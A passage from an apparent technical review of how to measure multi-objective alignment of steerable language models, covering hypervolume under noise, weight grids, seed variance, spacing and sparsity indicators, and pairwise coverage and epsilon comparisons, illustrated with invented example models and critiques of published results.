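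For average reward-model scores, the line exactly matches the result of choosing randomly between two models. For scores based on a model's loss, like those in Zhong and colleagues' chat tests, the line slightly understates how well the random choice does. The random choice gives a sample text the average of the two models' probabilities, and the logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms.

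Lines between settings are legitimate if someone would really run the system by choosing between those settings at random and users would accept it, though they may not. A system with an average of (5,5) that refuses half of the dangerous questions and answers the other half completely does not serve a person who wanted a moderate answer to each. The average for a single setting can also hide such a mixture across prompts, but choosing between settings at random deliberately creates one.

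The lines also do not reliably predict what the model does at untested weights. With Rewarded Soup, averaging parameters need not average the scores. When Zhong and colleagues tested it on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness, most of its settings clustered in one corner of the plot. Lee and colleagues call it an idealisation to assume that a single network can represent every mixture of its own settings. A random number generator outside the network avoids that limit, but the tester is then evaluating the network and the generator together.

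Interpolation can also hide failures. Suppose Model A scored (2,2) at equal weights, as in the earlier variation. The random choice can mix settings that aren't neighbours, so an even mixture of (4,8) and (8,4) still gives (6,6), the score that A lost. The interpolated hypervolume stays at 61, while the ordinary one falls from 54 to 50. Testers who report the interpolated figure should therefore also report the ordinary one, and apply the same rule to every model.

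### How fast a full grid grows

With two objectives, steps of 0.1 give eleven weight vectors. For more objectives, picture the total weight of 1 cut into $k$ equal portions, so that the step is $1/k$. The number of ways to hand the portions out to $m$ objectives is

$$\binom{k+m-1}{m-1}.$$

Zhong and colleagues used steps of 0.2 ($k=5$) for three, four and five objectives, which gives 21, 56 and 126 weight vectors respectively. For ten objectives they used steps of 0.25, which gives 715.

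The number of weightings that give every objective some weight is more informative than those totals. Giving each of the $m$ objectives one of the $k$ portions first leaves $\binom{k-1}{m-1}$ ways to distribute the rest.

| Objectives | Step | Weight vectors | With some weight on every objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 21 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 56 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 126 | 1 |
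| 10 | 0.25 | 715 | 0 |

Weight split into four portions can go to at most four objectives, so each of the 715 vectors gives zero weight to at least six of the ten, and only 210 give weight to four. The ten-objective hypervolumes, 0.12 for Panacea and 0.01 for Rewarded Soup, therefore measure only how well the two methods blend up to four chat styles at a time. The test vectors also differ from most of Panacea's training vectors, which were drawn uniformly at random and almost never give an objective a weight of exactly zero.

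A finer grid does not solve the problem. With ten objectives and steps of 0.1, the grid has 92,378 weight vectors, and only one of them gives every objective a nonzero weight.

Uniform random draws have the opposite weakness: with ten objectives, they almost never represent a user who cares mainly about one, because the largest weight in a random vector averages about 0.29. A sensible list for many objectives combines the corners (all the weight on one objective), the vector of equal weights, some blends of two or three objectives and a batch of random draws. The tester fixes the list before testing and uses it for all models. Lee and colleagues used thirteen vectors for three objectives, which matches no full grid (steps of a third give 10 and steps of a quarter give 15), so anyone who picks vectors this way should publish them.

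### Even weights, uneven scores

An even grid of weights does not promise an even set of scores. The standard reference for this is Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, and the reason shows up in a small calculation. Take a smooth front that gives the best harmlessness for each level of helpfulness, and let $w$ be the weight on helpfulness. The weighted sum is highest where a small gain in helpfulness, times $w$, exactly offsets the loss in harmlessness, times $1-w$. At that point the front falls by

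$$\frac{w}{1-w}$$

units of harmlessness per unit of helpfulness. Weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 thus select the places where the slope is 0, 1/3, 1, 3 and infinite. Where the front is almost straight, its slope hardly changes over a long stretch, and a small change of weight skips the whole stretch. Where the front bends sharply, many weights land on nearly the same point.

Consider another invented front, on which harmlessness equals $10 - x^2/10$ for a helpfulness $x$ between 0 and 10. An ideal model, trained to maximise the weighted sum exactly, would give these results:

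| Weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 1.67 | 9.72 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |

Every weight above two thirds gives the same point, (10, 0), and the first five tests found nothing between (5, 7.5) and that point. The hypervolume measured from (0, 0) is about 41.2. A sixth test at weight 0.9 would not change this, but one at weight 0.6 would find (7.5, 4.375) and raise the hypervolume to about 52.1.

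Testers can choose some of the weights after seeing initial results. The tester runs a coarse, even grid, finds the widest gap between neighbouring score vectors, and tests a weight between the two that produced them. Each model should get the same number of extra weights, because otherwise the model with the most gaps also gets the most points. The tester should also keep the original grid to see what users get at ordinary weights.

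Rescaling an objective also moves the points, because it changes the front's slope everywhere. A later method by Das and Dennis avoids both problems. It doesn't depend on the relative scales of the objectives, and evenly spread parameters produce evenly spread points on the front. But the method is a way of searching for solutions, and a tester can't vary its parameters in a language model that takes weights as input.

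An inward curve, or dent, in the front is a different kind of gap, and no choice of weights fills it. Suppose the only attainable score vectors are (1,9), (4,4) and (9,1), none of which dominates another. With weights that sum to 1, the weighted sum for (4,4) is always 4, while the better of the two outer vectors gets 5 at equal weights and more at any others. Maximising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line outwards until it touches the last attainable point, which is never inside a dent. A model trained to maximise a weighted sum would therefore jump from (1,9) to (9,1) as the weight on helpfulness, the first score, passes 0.5.

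How much this matters depends on whether users accept random choice. Flipping a coin between (1,9) and (9,1) gives an average of (5,5), which dominates (4,4). Users who accept that don't need the points in the dent, and Zhong and colleagues rely on this to prove that weighted sums recover the whole front. But if users want a consistent answer to each prompt, (4,4) may be the best balanced option available, and weighted sums miss it.

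Training can reach such points with the weighted Tchebycheff formula instead, which multiplies each score's shortfall from an ideal value by that objective's weight and makes the largest result as small as possible. With an ideal of (10,10) and equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 3 at (4,4) and 4.5 at either outer vector, so the formula selects (4,4). Zhong and colleagues tried this formula in Panacea with direct preference optimization. On Llama 2 its hypervolume was 0.334, against 0.337 for the weighted sum, so there is no sign that dents in the front hurt the weighted sum there. They consider the formula less suitable for reinforcement learning, because the highest attainable reward is hard to determine.

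### Noise raises hypervolume

*Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (Li, Jiang and Xue, 2026) defines the front for random outcomes by expected values. A tester can only estimate these values by averaging scores over a finite number of prompts and sampled answers, so each score vector has some error. Overestimates and underestimates affect hypervolume differently.

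Suppose a tester measures Model C at five weights. Its true scores are (7.5, 7.5) at every weight, but chance gives measured scores of (8, 7) at one weight, (7, 8) at another and (7, 7) at the other three. The measured scores average (7.2, 7.2), which is too low, yet the hypervolume from (0, 0) rises from 56.25 to 63 and passes Model B's 61.5. This happens because scores that are too high add area, while the (7, 7) points don't reduce it because better points dominate them.

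In general, if the errors average zero and are independent of each other, noise can only raise the expected hypervolume or leave it unchanged. When one setting's helpfulness score rises and everything else stays fixed, the area grows at a rate equal to the length of the part of its box's right-hand edge that no other box covers. As the edge moves right, the other boxes cover no more of it than before, so the rate never falls. A gain of 0.5 therefore adds at least as much area as a loss of 0.5 removes.

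The size of the effect depends on how close together the settings are. If the scores of individual answers vary around their prompt's average with a standard deviation of 3 (an invented figure), and each setting is tested on 100 prompts with one answer each, the standard error of a setting's average is 0.3. The expected hypervolume for Model C at five weights is then about 61.5, which is 5 units too high. Model B's is less than one unit too high, because errors of 0.3 only sometimes push one of its settings past the next, and Model A's is almost unchanged. On such a test, B and C are nearly equally likely to come out ahead.

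The inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so going from 100 to 400 prompts halves it. It grows with the number of settings because each one is another chance for a lucky score. With 2,000 answers to divide, a tester could measure five weights on 400 prompts, which overstates Model C by about 2.6 units, or twenty weights on 100 prompts, which overstates it by about 8. The finer grid that was fair to Model A therefore unfairly favors Model C unless each weight is still tested on many prompts.

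A model that completely ignores the preference weights and always picks the most probable next token gives identical answers at every weight, so its scores can't spread out. Scores can spread without real steering when answers are sampled, or when the wording of the weights changes the answers in irrelevant ways. This is more likely with separately trained models, because chance affects each one's training as well as its testing.

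Noise also causes errors in the list of non-dominated settings. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) notes that, by definition, discarding a dominated setting loses none of the best trade-offs, but this is guaranteed only for true scores. *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (2023) describes two kinds of mistake that occur with measured scores. Error by inclusion lets a dominated solution into the front, and error by exclusion leaves a good one out. Even with the right list, it adds, a user who chooses by the noisy scores may pick the less preferred option.

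### Fresh prompts and paired prompts

Researchers who study noisy optimisation usually test algorithms on formulas to which they add the noise themselves, so they can compute hypervolume from the noiseless values of the solutions an algorithm returned. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021) does this, and *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* reports that most papers in the area do the same. Language models can't be evaluated this way because their noiseless scores aren't known.

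*Handling Noise in Search-Based Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) computes two hypervolumes for each set of solutions. The "predicted" hypervolume uses the noisy values seen during the search, and the "effective" one uses averages over 30 repetitions of each solution. Reporting both shows how much of the predicted hypervolume was due to noise.

For a steerable model, a tester can run a similar check by splitting the prompts in two, using the first half to find the non-dominated settings and the second half to score them. In the example above, the tester would select Model C's (8, 7) and (7, 8) on the first half, and the same two settings might score (7.6, 7.4) and (7.4, 7.6) on the second. Their hypervolume would then be 57.7, which puts Model C behind Model B again. To use all the data, the tester can swap the halves and average the two results.

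Splitting the prompts makes each setting's score unbiased, because the prompts used to select a setting are no longer used to score it. The hypervolume is still somewhat inflated, because the new scores have their own errors and hypervolume again takes the best of them. Each new score also comes from half as many prompts as before. With only a few hundred prompts, a larger test set is the more reliable remedy.

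*Mind the Gap* (2022) addresses the choice of settings for machine-learning systems, where researchers select on validation data and report on test data. Some settings that are non-dominated on the validation data turn out to be dominated on the test data. The paper proposes computing an optimistic and a pessimistic hypervolume for the selected settings on the test data. The two are equal if no selected setting has become dominated. One method convincingly beats another if its pessimistic hypervolume exceeds the other's optimistic one, a demanding standard that is useful for headline claims.

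To attach an uncertainty to the difference between two models, a tester can resample prompts in pairs:

1. From a test set of $n$ prompts, draw $n$ with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Recompute every score vector of both models from the same draw, and then both hypervolumes, with the reference point fixed.
3. Record the difference, and repeat a thousand times or more.

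The middle 95% of the recorded differences gives an approximate interval. Using the same draw for both models matters because some prompts are hard for every model. If prompt difficulty also has a standard deviation of 3 and affects both models equally, the difference between their average scores over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.42 when they share prompts and 0.6 when they don't. Each resample adds noise to already noisy scores, so the interval can be too high for a model like C. The method works best when the two models' settings are about equally far apart.

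For the same total number of answers, testing new prompts gives a more precise average than repeating old ones. With the same two standard deviations, one answer to each of a thousand prompts gives an average with a standard error of 0.13. Ten answers to each of a hundred prompts give 0.31, because repeats don't reduce the error that comes from which hundred prompts the tester picked. When comparing models, pairing usually removes only part of this disadvantage, because prompts that suit one model may not suit the other. Repeats make sense when good prompts are scarce.

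### Seeds and the summarisation result

Resampling prompts doesn't measure the variation that comes from training. Training the same method again with a different random seed gives a somewhat different model, so a claim about a method has to account for this variation, which only repeated training can measure. The compute required depends heavily on the method. Based on the GPU hours that Lee and colleagues report for BeaverTails, training MAESTRO with five seeds would take about 45 GPU hours, while training eleven separate models with five seeds each would take about 510.

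Lee and colleagues trained each of the five methods in their hypervolume table with five seeds. Bone Soups is the strongest of the other four on all three tasks. The table gives the mean hypervolume and the standard deviation across seeds. The last column is the lead over Bone Soups divided by the standard error of the difference, both calculated from these figures.

| Task | MAESTRO | Bone Soups | Lead | Lead in standard errors |
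|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless–helpful | 10.590 ± 0.221 | 9.475 ± 0.107 | 1.115 | 10.2 |
| Humor–helpful | 8.867 ± 0.279 | 6.976 ± 0.373 | 1.891 | 9.1 |
| Summary–faithful | 1.478 ± 0.111 | 1.470 ± 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.2 |

The first two leads are far larger than anything five seeds would produce by chance. The third, 0.008, is too small to distinguish from chance. Dividing each standard deviation by $\sqrt{5}$ gives standard errors of 0.050 and 0.012 for the two means. Combined, they give a standard error of 0.051 for the difference, more than six times the difference. A 95% interval that allows for the unequal spreads (Welch's method) runs from about −0.13 to 0.14. If the results follow a normal distribution, a new MAESTRO run would beat a new Bone Soups run about 53% of the time. Confirming the difference would take well over a thousand seeds per method, and it is too small to justify that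 many runs.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless state that MAESTRO attains the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives. This is true of the averages, but the results show a difference between the methods on only two pairs. The third is a tie with Bone Soups, whose standard deviation is a quarter as large as MAESTRO's. Even the gap to the third-placed method, Rewards-in-Context at 1.321 ± 0.035, is only about three standard errors. With five seeds, that is moderate evidence, and it is weaker after allowing for the number of comparisons in the table.

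Part of MAESTRO's larger spread may come from the task. Lee and colleagues note that many of the weights tested on summarisation give dominated points. The hypervolume then depends on a few settings, and a good or bad result at one of them changes it more than it would on a front with many points.

If all five seeds are tested on the same posts, the spread across seeds does not include variation from the choice of posts, so the prompts still need to be resampled. Averaging over seeds also does not remove the upward bias from noise, because each seed's hypervolume already includes it.

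Repeating a run with new seeds also doesn't test the settings that developers choose by hand. Lee and colleagues report that Bone Soups' front collapsed on the assistant task when they trained it on a 0.6 mixture instead of 0.7, although they say its original paper suggests 0.6 as optimal. They did train both methods at three values of one shared setting, the learning rate, and MAESTRO had the better front at each.

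Researchers in evolutionary optimisation usually run each algorithm many times and compare the results with a rank-based test. *Racing Multi-Objective Selection Probabilities*, a 2014 study of noisy test problems, ran each algorithm 25 times per setting and compared hypervolumes with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test requires paired results. With five pairs of runs, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625, which misses the usual 5% threshold, while with six pairs it is 0.031. Runs of two methods trained with unrelated seeds don't form natural pairs, but the Wilcoxon rank-sum test can compare them as separate groups. With five seeds per method, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.008, which occurs only if every run of one method beats every run of the other.

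## Measuring how evenly and how widely the scores are spread

Papers that report hypervolume often add one or two indicators of how a model's score vectors are distributed. A wide spread matters to users with strong priorities. Zhong and colleagues give the examples of children, who need an extremely safe assistant, and chemists, who know the hazards and mainly want help. An even spread matters to users in between, who want a small change in the weights to produce a small change in the answers.

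Zhong and colleagues asked their model, Panacea, how cars get stolen at each of five weight vectors. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused. With 0.25 on helpfulness, it already listed methods, and raising that weight to 1 mostly added detail and advice on prevention. One prompt is weak evidence, but here the biggest change came between the first two settings, a step so coarse that a user who wanted something in between had no setting to choose.

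### Three formulas

Spacing comes from a 1995 thesis by Schott on fault-tolerant design. For $N$ score vectors, let $d_i$ be the distance from vector $i$ to its nearest neighbour and $\bar d$ the average of these distances. Then

$$\text{spacing} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

It is zero when every vector is equally far from its nearest neighbour.

Sparsity is newer. Xu, Tian and colleagues (2020) used it to compare robot controllers in *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control*. For each objective $j$, sort the $N$ scores and take the gaps $g_{j,1}, \dots, g_{j,N-1}$ between neighbours. With $m$ objectives,

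$$\text{sparsity} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} g_{j,i}^2.$$

Maximum spread, from Zitzler, Deb and Thiele (2000), measures how widely the scores are spread. If $R_j$ is the range from the lowest to the highest score on objective $j$, maximum spread is $\sqrt{R_1^2 + \dots + R_m^2}$, the length of the diagonal of a box with sides $R_1, \dots, R_m$.

For the invented Model A, the gaps are 3, 2, 2 and 1 on helpfulness and 1, 2, 2 and 3 on harmlessness. Their squares sum to 36, and dividing by 4 gives a sparsity of 9. Model B's eight gaps are all 0.5, so its sparsity is 0.5.

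| Indicator | Better | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing, city-block distance | Lower | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spacing, straight-line distance | Lower | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsity | Lower | 9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Maximum spread | Higher | 11.31 | 2.83 | 0 |

Spacing depends only on whether the distances between neighbours are equal, so Models A and B tie under city-block distance (the sum of the gaps on the objectives), even though A's neighbours are 4 apart and B's are 1 apart. Model C gets a perfect result on every row except maximum spread.

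### Why a narrow model gets a low sparsity

Sparsity has two parts, and only one of them concerns evenness. The average of a list of squared numbers equals the square of their average plus their variance. On objective $j$ the average gap is $R_j/(N-1)$, so if $S$ is the maximum spread and $V_j$ the variance of the gaps on that objective,

$$\text{sparsity} = \frac{S^2}{(N-1)^2} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} V_j.$$

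For Model A this is 8 + 1, with 8 from its reach and 1 from its uneven steps. For Model B it is 0.5 + 0. A model can therefore have low sparsity because its scores move in small, regular steps across a wide range or because they hardly move.

The confusion is worse for steerable models than for optimizers. A wide gap in an optimizer's list means that options are missing, but a steerable model's user can ask for a weight between two tested ones. If Model A's scores at new weights fall on the straight lines between its tested scores, its sparsity is 2.25 with nine weights and 0.56 with seventeen, which is about what Model B gets with five. When two models are tested at the same weights, a larger gap mostly means the model responded more strongly to the same change in weight, as its developers wanted.

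A simple correction is to divide sparsity by its first part, $S^2/(N-1)^2$. The ratio is 1 when the steps on each objective are equal and rises as they become uneven. It is 1.125 for Model A and 1 for Model B, so A's steps are almost as regular as B's, and its range is four times as wide. For Model C the ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, as it should be for a model with no steps.

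Spacing has a different weakness, as it can miss large gaps between points. Suppose a model scores (1,9), (1.5,8.5), (8.5,1.5) and (9,1). Every point is 1 away from its nearest neighbour in city-block distance, so spacing is 0 despite the large gap in the middle. Sparsity does reflect the gap, with a value of 33, or 2.3 after the correction.

Maximum spread depends only on the extreme scores, and it can rise when answers get worse. If Model A's most harmless setting fell from (1,9) to (−5,9), its maximum spread would grow from 11.31 to 16.12, even though the new setting is worse. Discarding dominated points wouldn't remove the new setting, because no other setting reaches 9 on harmlessness.

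### Different formulas under the same name

*Interactive Hyperparameter Optimization in Multi-Objective Problems via Preference Learning* (Giovanelli, Tornede and colleagues, 2023) computes spacing as above, with city-block distances. Zhong and colleagues use straight-line distances and divide by $N$ instead of $N-1$. Models A and B tie under city-block distance, but B scores better under straight-line distance because A's diagonal steps are then slightly shorter than its other steps.

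The definition of sparsity varies more between papers. Zhong and colleagues also divide by the number of objectives, which halves the figures for Models A and B to 4.5 and 0.25. This doesn't affect a ranking within one table, but figures from papers that use different definitions can't be compared. Zhong and colleagues also include every evaluated setting, whereas de las Heras Molins and colleagues first discard the dominated ones. In the earlier variation where Model A scores (2,2) at equal weights, its sparsity is 17.3 without that setting and 11 with it, so keeping a setting that no user would want makes the set look denser.

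With three or more objectives, sparsity can also depend on how the points are ordered. The formula above sorts each objective separately, but Zhong and colleagues measure the gaps between whole score vectors, taken in what they call a non-dominated sort order. This sort groups points into layers by dominance but leaves points within a layer unordered, and on a good front most points share a layer. For example, none of the invented points (6,0,0), (0,6,0), (0,0,6) and (2,2,2) dominates another. Sorting each objective separately gives a sparsity of 20. Measuring between whole vectors gives 40 if (2,2,2) comes second and 56 if it comes last, before dividing by the number of objectives. A paper that tests ten objectives this way needs to publish its ordering rule.

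Researchers also disagree about what a low value means. De las Heras Molins and colleagues say it shows a denser set, which might allow finer selection, while Zhong and colleagues take it to mean the points are more evenly distributed. The identity above implies that neither reading is safe unless the range is known.

### Panacea's loss on both measures

Zhong and colleagues report spacing and sparsity for Panacea and for Rewarded Soup. In the three tests that used reinforcement learning, Panacea had the larger hypervolume each time, but the other two indicators don't always agree:

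| Test | Sparsity, Rewarded Soup | Sparsity, Panacea | Spacing, Rewarded Soup | Spacing, Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless (Llama 1) | 7392.91 | 2758.59 | 329.53 | 207.19 |
| Helpful, harmless (Llama 2) | 890.4 | 5332.88 | 90.38 | 275.7 |
| Helpful, harmless, concise (Llama 2) | 211.96 | 48.44 | 65.15 | 65.78 |

In the second row, Rewarded Soup is clearly better on both indicators, with one sixth of Panacea's sparsity and one third of its spacing. Zhong and colleagues print both figures in bold but do not discuss them. They say the table demonstrates Panacea's dominance, and they describe its fronts as consistently broader and "more evenly distributed". Their own numbers for this row contradict the claim about evenness.

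Zhong and colleagues' first claim, that Panacea's front was broader, may explain why. Both methods were tested at the same eleven weights, so the square root of the ratio between their sparsities compares their typical step lengths. Panacea's steps were about 2.4 times as long, as one would expect if its front was broader. Spacing also grows with step length, because doubling every distance doubles the standard deviation. Relative to step length, Panacea's spacing was only about 1.25 times Rewarded Soup's. The table gives no measure of extent, so a reader cannot check how much of the sparsity gap comes from a difference in extent.

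Zhong and colleagues also plotted fronts from three random seeds on this test and report that Panacea's fronts dominated Rewarded Soup's. If so, Rewarded Soup scored better on both indicators even though its fronts were dominated, so neither indicator is Pareto-compliant.

In the third row, spacing does not reflect a gap in Rewarded Soup's points. Most of them were in one corner of the plot on this test, while Zhong and colleagues describe Panacea's as very evenly distributed. Yet the two spacings are nearly the same, with Rewarded Soup's slightly lower. Spacing can stay low when points cluster, because each point in a tight cluster has a near neighbour at a similar distance. Sparsity was more than four times higher for Rewarded Soup, in line with the plot.

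The published figures seem to include an unstated multiplier. In the tests with direct preference optimization, scores are accuracies between 0 and 1. With two objectives, no two points can be more than 1.41 apart, so spacing, the standard deviation of such distances, can't exceed 0.71. The reported spacings on helpfulness and harmlessness run from 2.51 to 3.71, which a factor of 1,000 would make plausible. A constant factor wouldn't change which method wins, but it would mean the numbers aren't distances in reward units.

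### Models that collapse to one point

A model with a single score vector has no gaps, so the sparsity formula divides zero by zero. If the tester lists the same vector once per weight, as with Model C, the formula gives 0, the best possible value. The result therefore depends on whether the tester merges duplicates, which papers rarely mention.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) handles this case explicitly, though for robot control rather than language. Simulated teachers with conflicting preferences, such as fast running and low energy use, compare clips of a robot's behaviour, and LEMUR learns a separate reward model for each teacher. It then trains six policies that trade off the teachers' preferences differently. One baseline, FPbRL, combines the preferences using a fixed fairness formula and produces only one policy.

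Adikari and colleagues warn that a front that has collapsed to a single solution can have a low sparsity, which looks favourable, and they leave FPbRL's sparsity undefined. (In the text they report that this happened on three of the four tasks, but their table has a dash for all four.) On the drawer-closing task, FPbRL's average hypervolume was 2.90 million against LEMUR's 2.40 million, with large variation across seeds. Entering 0 for sparsity instead of a dash would have put FPbRL ahead of LEMUR on both indicators, although it failed to close the drawer.

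They are less careful about narrow fronts that have not fully collapsed. They conclude that LEMUR's policies are more uniformly distributed than those of PbMORL, a baseline that also trains six policies, because LEMUR's average sparsity was lower on all four tasks. On the drawer task, the averages were 429 for LEMUR and 3,814 for PbMORL, but the standard deviations were almost as large, and PbMORL had the larger average hypervolume. The difference was clearest on a hopping robot, where LEMUR had a sparsity of 250 against PbMORL's 1,068 and also a larger hypervolume. Even there, LEMUR's front could be narrower, since Model B beats Model A on both indicators while covering a quarter of the range. Ruling that out would require the spread, which they don't report.

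### What happens when developers aim at evenness

Filling gaps in a front can be worthwhile even when it barely changes hypervolume. In *PA2D-MORL*, Hu and Luo (2024) train sets of robot controllers with a step that finds the largest gaps in the current front and pushes the policies on either side towards each other. The step also pushes the best policy on each objective further out. On a simulated running robot, leaving this step out roughly quadrupled sparsity, from 260 to 1,060, but cut hypervolume by less than 1%. Part of the difference may come from the number of points, because the method keeps every non-dominated policy it finds and extra training can find more.

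Giovanelli and colleagues show what happens when a developer aims at one indicator alone. They tuned the training settings of neural networks, where each configuration yields a front that trades accuracy against energy use. They repeated the tuning with different indicators as the target, on 32 datasets with three seeds each. The averages were:

| Tuned for | Hypervolume (higher is better) | Spacing (lower is better) | Maximum spread (higher is better) |
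|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Spacing | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Maximum spread | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.65 |

Tuning for spacing gave more evenly spaced fronts, but they were no wider than those tuned for hypervolume and had a third less hypervolume. Tuning for spread more than tripled the width, with the same loss of hypervolume. Tuning for hypervolume didn't produce wide fronts either, so a tester who cares about width has to measure it directly.

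### Using these indicators

Testers should compare models only at the same weights and with the same number of points, because sparsity falls as points are added. They should also print the formula. If they discard dominated settings, some models will end up with fewer points than others, so the table should include the number remaining for each model. A model left with one distinct point should get a dash instead of a sparsity value.

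Papers should report extent alongside every measure of evenness. The lowest and highest scores on each objective are more informative than maximum spread, because a reader can see whether a wide range comes from excellent scores at one end or terrible ones at the other. A reader can also use them to compute the corrected sparsity. All of these values depend on the units of the axes, so the scale has to be fixed before calculating them.

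Evenness alone is not a sound basis for ranking models. The invented model that always scores (9,9) dominates Models A, B and C, but it has only one point and so no gaps to measure. Spacing and sparsity are useful for describing a front after hypervolume and dominance comparisons have shown that its scores are good.

How much reach to give up for fine control depends on the users, and Giovanelli and colleagues suggest asking them. Their system shows a person pairs of fronts, asks which is better, and learns a scoring rule from the answers. With 28 comparisons from a simulated user who preferred wide fronts, tuning by the learned rule reached a maximum spread of 0.61, close to the 0.65 from tuning for spread directly. Each simulated user followed one of four standard indicators, so the result doesn't show how consistently real people would choose. In practice, the method is also limited to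 two objectives, because people find it hard to compare fronts in more dimensions.

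## Counting dominated points and measuring gaps between two models

Hypervolume, spacing and sparsity each score one model at a time. A tester can also compare two models' solution sets directly, by counting how many points in one set are dominated by points in the other or by measuring how far one set falls short of the other.

### Coverage in both directions

Coverage is the share of one set's points that some point of another set dominates or equals. For solution sets $X$ and $Y$,

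$$\mathrm{cov}(X,Y)=\frac{\left|\{\,y\in Y:\ \text{some } x\in X \text{ dominates or equals } y\,\}\right|}{|Y|}.$$

The invented Model B covers three of Model A's five points, so its coverage of A is 60%. Its (6,8) covers A's (4,8), its (7,7) covers (6,6), and its (8,6) covers (8,4). B never reaches 9 on either objective, so it doesn't cover A's (1,9) or (9,1). A covers none of B's points, so its coverage of B is 0%.

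The two figures need not sum to 100%, which is why Ibrahim and colleagues say that a comparison requires both. A's 0% alone could mean either that B's set dominates A's or that the two are incomparable. The 60% in the other direction shows that they are incomparable, since B's set would dominate only at 100%.

| | Share of A's points | Share of B's points | Share of C's points |
|---|---|---|---|
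| A covers | – | 0% | 0% |
| B covers | 60% | – | 0% |
| C covers | 20% | 60% | – |

Model C, which does not respond to its weights, wins both of its comparisons because it has no weak setting for another model to cover and its point, (7.5, 7.5), lies above the middle of both other sets.

Coverage doesn't measure the size of a gap. B covers A's (4,8) and (8,4) only because the two models tie on one objective at each point. If A scored 8.01 instead of 8 at both points, a difference no user could notice, B's coverage would fall from 60% to 20%. But if A's (6,6) fell to (0,0), B's coverage would stay at 60%.

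The count also becomes less informative as objectives are added, because solutions from different sets become increasingly incomparable (Li and Yao, 2017, *Dominance Move*). If two vectors have independent random scores from the same distribution, the chance that the first dominates the second is 1 in 4 with two objectives and about 1 in 1,000 with ten. With ten objectives, coverage near zero in both directions is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good.

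### When the winners form a circle

Coverage can leave three models without any order. Consider three more invented models, F, G and H, with three settings each:

| Weight on helpfulness | Model F | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3,10) | (2,9) | (1,8) |
| 0.5 | (4,4) | (6,6) | (5,5) |
| 1 | (9,2) | (8,1) | (10,3) |

F covers two of G's three points, while G covers one of F's. G beats H and H beats F by the same margin, so the comparisons form a cycle. Majority voting can produce cycles for the same reason, with each weight here corresponding to one voter.

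Dominance between whole sets can't do this, because a set that dominates a second set also dominates everything the second one dominates. One-set indicators can't either, because they give each set a single number, and numbers can be ranked. For example, measured from (0,0), F and G both have a hypervolume of 44 and H has 43.

A paper that compares only its own method with each baseline can't show whether the results form a circle, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Readers need the full table, with every pair compared in both directions, before they can trust a ranking by number of pairwise wins.

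### Dominance at the same weight

Coverage compares every point of one model with every point of the other, regardless of the weights that produced them. A stricter count compares the two models only at the same weight. By this count, B dominates A at only one of the five weights, 0.5, where (7,7) beats (6,6).

The other two points that B covers are A's (4,8) and (8,4), but B beats them only at different weights. A user who puts 0.25 on helpfulness gets (4,8) from A and (6.5,7.5) from B, and neither dominates. B beats (4,8) only when the user puts no weight on helpfulness. The same happens at 0.75, where A gives (8,4) and B beats it only at weight 1.

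Coverage is the more useful count for a developer who will look at all the results and pick one setting to ship. Someone who enters weights and uses the output without comparing settings needs the count at equal weights. That count depends on how each model responds to a given weight, so a model can do worse just because it moves faster along the same front. For Model C the two counts always agree because all its settings give the same scores. It dominates one of A's settings and three of B's by either count.

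### The smallest bonus that closes the gap

The additive epsilon indicator measures the distance that coverage leaves out. It is the smallest bonus that a tester must add to every score in one set so that the set covers the other. With higher scores better,

$$\varepsilon(X,Y)=\max_{y\in Y}\ \min_{x\in X}\ \max_{j}\,(y_j-x_j).$$

For each point of $Y$, the formula finds the smallest bonus that lets some point of $X$ cover it, then takes the largest of these bonuses. Model A needs a bonus of 2 to match Model B. B's (6,8) is one of the points that requires the full 2, because A's (4,8) is 2 short on helpfulness and A's (6,6) is 2 short on harmlessness. B needs a bonus of only 1 to match A's scores of 9 at each end of the front.

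If one set dominates another, only the dominated set needs a positive bonus to match the other. The two values therefore identify dominance without a reference point, but they don't always separate incomparable sets. For example, A and C each need a bonus of 1.5 to match the other, and B and C each need 0.5.

Li and Yao mainly object that a single point decides the result. If B's middle setting rose from (7,7) to (8,8), it would dominate all of B's other settings, but A would still need a bonus of 2, B would still need a bonus of 1, and neither coverage figure would change. The indicator also uses only the worst objective. In an example like Li and Yao's, one solution beats another by 1 on nine objectives and loses by 1 on the tenth, yet each needs a bonus of 1.

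Their alternative, the dominance move, is the smallest total distance that a set's points must move for the set to cover the other. It is 4 for A and 2 for B. A's shortest move takes one point to (8,8), which covers all of B, while B has to raise two points by 1 each. Improving B's middle setting to (8,8) would leave these totals unchanged too. Li and Yao give an exact method for computing the dominance move with two objectives.

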